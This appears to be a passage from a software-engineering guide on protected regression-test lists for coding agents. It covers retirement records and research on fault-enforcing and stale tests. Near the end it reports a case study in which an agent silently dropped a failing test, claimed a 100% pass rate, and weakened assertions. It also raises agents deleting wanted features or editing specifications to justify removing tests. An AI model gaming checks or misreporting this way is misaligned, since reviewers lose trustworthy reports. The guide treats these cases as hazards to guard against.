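Some baseline edits have to merge with the code they apply to. If a moved file's allowance arrived before the file, the agent could use it for new violations, and if it arrived afterward, the move would fail the check. An approved exception also has to merge with the code that needs it. If the tool fails when the stored number is too high, a pull request that fixes violations has to lower the baseline too.

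In these cases, the agent can put the baseline edit in a separate commit so a reviewer can read it on its own. The gate can also list each changed entry next to the rename, fix or approved request that explains it, and fail if any entry has no explanation.

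## When should a protected test be retired?

When a pull request takes a test off a never-regress list, someone has to show that the project no longer needs it. There are four good reasons. Take a shop's website that lists a customer's orders in pages of 20:

- **The team removed the feature on purpose.** It drops the printable order list, so the printing test has nothing left to run.
- **The required behavior changed.** The team decides to show 50 orders per page, and a test that expects 20 fails.
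- **The test duplicates another.** Two agents each wrote a test that the newest order comes first.
- **The test was wrong from the start.** It expects canceled orders to count toward the customer's total spending, which nobody ever wanted.

A list that only grows blocks the change in all four cases because a listed test is missing or fails, as it would after a real regression. This is a nuisance in the first three cases, but in the last, the gate keeps the bug in place by blocking a correct repair.

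### Tests that enforce a fault

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often a model writes a test that expects faulty behavior. They planted small artificial faults in and around the code changed by 145 merged pull requests from the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed and that some model-written test could detect. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code and the faulty new code, but never the correct new code. The model wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to make the test pass.

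The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code:

| Result on faulty code | Result on correct code | What the test does | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| fails | passes | reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| passes | passes | misses the difference | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| fails | fails | nothing useful | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

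In one SciPy example, the fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error, and the model wrote a test that expects that error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. A generated test that expects an ordinary call to fail is therefore worth rechecking.

A never-regress list admits only tests that have passed, so when code has a fault, the list can include tests that enforce the fault but not tests that reveal it. Of the tests that passed on the faulty code, 11% in Qiskit, 21% in SciPy and 29% in pandas enforced the fault. These rates apply only to code with a fault that the project's tests had missed. If one in 20 tests on a list came from such code, about 5 to 14 of every 1,000 listed tests would enforce a fault.

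When someone repairs a fault that a protected test expects, the test passes on the base and fails on the head every time. Rerunning it on both versions would expose a flaky test, but here the consistent results make the repair look more like a regression. An agent that sees these results may well undo the repair.

Fault-enforcing tests rarely stop enforcing their faults on their own. Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 of them through up to 49 later pull requests, planting the same fault in each new version of the code. At the end, 83% to 91% still enforced their fault, depending on the project. Nearly all the others stopped because developers had rewritten the affected code, which removed the fault but left the test in the suite. The generated tests came to detect the fault in only seven cases, all in pandas. Developers' own tests later caught it in 36% of cases in SciPy, but in only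 6% to 8% in the other two projects.

These figures probably overstate how long a real fault would last. The planted faults existed only in the researchers' copies, so no user could complain about them and no developer had a reason to look for them.

Fault-enforcing tests also accumulated. In a second experiment, Charoosaei and colleagues kept adding faults to the same codebase, each with a test that enforced it, until some versions contained more than 20 faults. At the end, tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults, and the other faults almost never changed a test's result. The researchers call this a deliberately adverse stress test, so it isn't an estimate of how many such tests a real project has. A stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might notice more of the faults, but a process that accepts only tests that pass on the current code discards the fault-revealing ones whichever model writes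 them.

They advise reviewers to compare a test's expected values with the specification or the pull request description, not with the current code's output. They also suggest that tools report a failing generated test as a possible fault, instead of repairing or discarding it as existing tools do. Reporting these failures is sensible but takes work, because for every test that revealed a fault, the model wrote six to eight that failed on both versions, and somebody would have to separate them.

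### How agents treat existing tests

*Testing with Coding Agents* suggests that agents remove fewer old tests than people do. If they often removed them, they would remove some that should be kept. The table compares pull requests that involved an agent with others of the same size in the same repository. An odds ratio above 1 means that the pull requests involving an agent made a given change more often, and each range covers three kinds of test change.

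| Task | Odds ratio | Difference per 100 pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Add a test | 1.50 to 1.58 | 7 to 10 more |
| Modify a test | 0.70 to 0.76 | 5 to 8 fewer |
| Delete a test | 0.51 to 0.77 | 1 to 4 fewer |

Agent-supported pull requests and other pull requests differed least in how often they deleted tests that call product code changed in the same pull request (3.7% compared with 4.6%). Among pull requests that changed only tests, 4.6% of the agent-supported ones deleted a test, compared with 8.1% of the others. Agents may delete tests mainly when a code change forces them to, and rarely just to tidy up, but the researchers didn't check whether the tested code had been removed.

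*Testing with Coding Agents* raises the possibility that obsolete tests pile up wherever agents do most of the work. The study can't confirm this because it counts how many pull requests add or delete a test, not how a test suite grows. That would require following projects over time. Developers may also give agents the tasks that need new tests and do the clean-up themselves. A never-regress list would presumably widen the gap between additions and deletions, because it adds tests automatically and makes deleting them harder.

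Some obsolete tests are hard to find because they never fail. In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a test stale if it still passes after a change but no longer properly checks the new behavior. Their example comes from jsoup, a Java library for reading HTML. A commit changed where jsoup puts line breaks in its output, and three tests failed. A fourth, `unwrap`, still passed because it removed line breaks before comparing the text. The developers rewrote it to compare the formatted output. The three agents the researchers examined in detail repaired all the failing tests but left `unwrap` unchanged.

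The full benchmark has 314 commits from 10 Java projects. Agents received the new product code with the old tests and had to update the tests. The researchers compared the agents' choices with the developers' changes. Across seven combinations of agent and model, agents found 68% of the tests that broke but only 42% of the stale ones. Their average F1 score, which also penalizes wrong choices, was 59.9% for breaking tests and 35.8% for stale ones.

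Shang and colleagues' explanation is that agents run the tests, fix what fails, and stop when everything passes and coverage looks adequate. The models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, are now several releases old, and an agent got no credit for updating a test that the developers had overlooked. Still, the seven combinations scored within four points of each other overall, so the problem isn't specific to one model.

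A never-regress list can't find stale tests either, because it also depends on failures. *Testing with Coding Agents* proposes that, before an agent writes new tests, its software look up the existing tests of the code being changed and prompt the agent to decide whether each should be updated or removed. This kind of lookup produces many false alarms. When Shang and colleagues searched for tests that call the changed code, they found 59% of the stale ones, but only 2% of the tests they flagged needed a change. The search produced over 39,000 false alarms, or about 124 per commit. An agent, unlike a person, can read that many tests for every change.

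### The retirement record

A retirement record should contain the test's full name, the requirement that ended, proof that it ended, the test that replaces the old one, and the name of an approver other than the author. The proof and the replacement depend on the reason:

| Reason | Proof | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Feature removed | the decision to remove it, and a search showing that nothing still uses the code | usually none |
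| Required behavior changed | the old and new versions of the requirement | a test of the new behavior |
| Duplicate | the remaining test kills every mutant that the old one kills | the remaining test |
| Wrong from the start | the requirement that the expected value contradicts | a test with the correct value |

Missing code doesn't prove that a requirement ended, because the agent may have deleted a feature the team still wants, as agents working alone often did in Wynter's experiment. Proof that the requirement ended also has to come from outside the pull request. Otherwise, the agent can authorize the test's retirement by editing the specification in the same change, unless the approver checks the specification too.

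Before retiring a test as a duplicate, a team can require evidence that another test catches the same mutants. Equal coverage isn't enough, because coverage doesn't measure what a test checks. Comparing mutants is slower, but keeping a duplicate adds little more than its run time.

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), a case study of agents that repair tests, shows why the record's author shouldn't also approve it. After several failed attempts to repair one navigation test, the agent silently removed it from the suite and reported a 100% pass rate for the rest. In other cases, it replaced strict checks with trivial ones. The study concludes that a person should review changes to assertions and to the set of tests. If a record had been required, the agent would have had to give a reason for removing the test, and failure to repair it isn't one of the four accepted reasons.

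The gate can then calculate the tests that must pass:

required tests = (listed tests − retired tests) + replacements

The check should accept a retirement only if the record is complete and approved and any replacement test passes on the head commit. It should also require a record whenever the old version of a protected test fails on the new code, even if the agent's edited version passes.

Records should stay in the repository after the merge. If an agent later restores the old test from the project's history, the gate can show the record of why the team retired it.

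### Changing the page size from 20 to 50

Suppose the shop's old test, `test_pages_of_20`, creates 45 orders and checks that they are split into pages of 20, 20 and 5, with every order appearing exactly once. The team now wants 50 orders per page. An agent changes the setting, all 45 orders appear on one page, and the test fails.

The quickest repair is to expect one page of 45 orders. The test then passes, but it no longer reaches a second page. It would still pass if the page size were 100, or if the second page repeated orders from the first. A proper replacement creates 120 orders, expects pages of 50, 50 and 20, and keeps the check that every order appears once, because that requirement still applies.

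Running all three tests on three versions of the code shows the difference:

| Test | Base (20 per page) | Head (50 per page) | Mutant (100 per page) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test, 45 orders | passes | fails | fails |
| Quick repair, 45 orders on one page | fails | passes | passes |
| Replacement, 120 orders | fails | passes | fails |

Comparing only base and head makes the quick repair look as good as the replacement. The mutant exposes it. None of these results shows that 50 is the right number, though, so the record has to refer to the team's decision:

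| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | `test_orders.py::test_pages_of_20` |
| Requirement that ended | the order list shows 20 orders per page |
| Proof | change request 214, in which the product manager sets the page size to 50 |
| Replacement | `test_orders.py::test_pages_of_50` |
| Approver | the code owner of the order pages, who didn't write the change |

The approver reads the change request, checks that the replacement keeps every part of the old test that still applies, and approves the record, which merges in the same pull request as the new page size.

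The change also makes another test stale. `test_export` creates 30 orders and checks that all 30 appear in a downloaded file. It would have caught an export that stopped after the first page when pages held 20 orders, but now that they hold 50, it passes even with that bug. The gate doesn't detect this, so the agent or the reviewer has to look for other tests that depend on the old page size, and raise the number of orders to 120 in `test_export` too.

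The team can avoid most of this work next time by having tests read the page size from the settings and create enough orders for three pages. Then only one small test needs to contain the number 50, and the team would retire only that test if the number changes again.

### Do protected tests preserve bad design?

Retirement records are for tests whose requirement has ended or never existed. Forestwalk's *Test Coverage Won't Save You* objects more broadly that tests and coverage ratchets preserve the existing design whether or not it is good. It responds to Garry Tan, an investor who recommends 90% coverage on every pull request and writes that "tests are the ratchet". Suppose agents have written three ways to fetch data, each with its own tests. Coverage is excellent, but anyone merging the three into one has to deal with all those tests first. In the meantime, the next agent may copy any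 of the three or add a fourth.

Forestwalk says that tests protect behavior, but that teams need other checks and human review to evaluate the design. It doesn't want fewer tests. One of its checks looks for competing patterns before an agent opens a pull request, and another runs every night to look for tests that protect patterns the team has abandoned. Forestwalk admits that these checks miss things and can be noisy.

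This division of labor is right, but it works only if the tests check behavior. `test_pages_of_50` requests pages and checks the orders on them, so the team can rewrite all the code behind the order list and keep the test. Suppose another test uses a mock to check that an internal function, `OrderCache.load`, is called exactly once. That test fails if someone removes the cache, even if customers see the same pages. Nobody required a cache, so the team can retire the test as wrong from the start and replace it with one that checks what customers see.

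Reviewers can prevent many of these cases by asking, before a test joins the list, whether a complete rewrite with the same behavior would still pass the test. A coverage floor causes less trouble because it isn't tied to specific tests. The team can delete two of the three ways to fetch data along with their tests, as long as tests still cover the code that remains.
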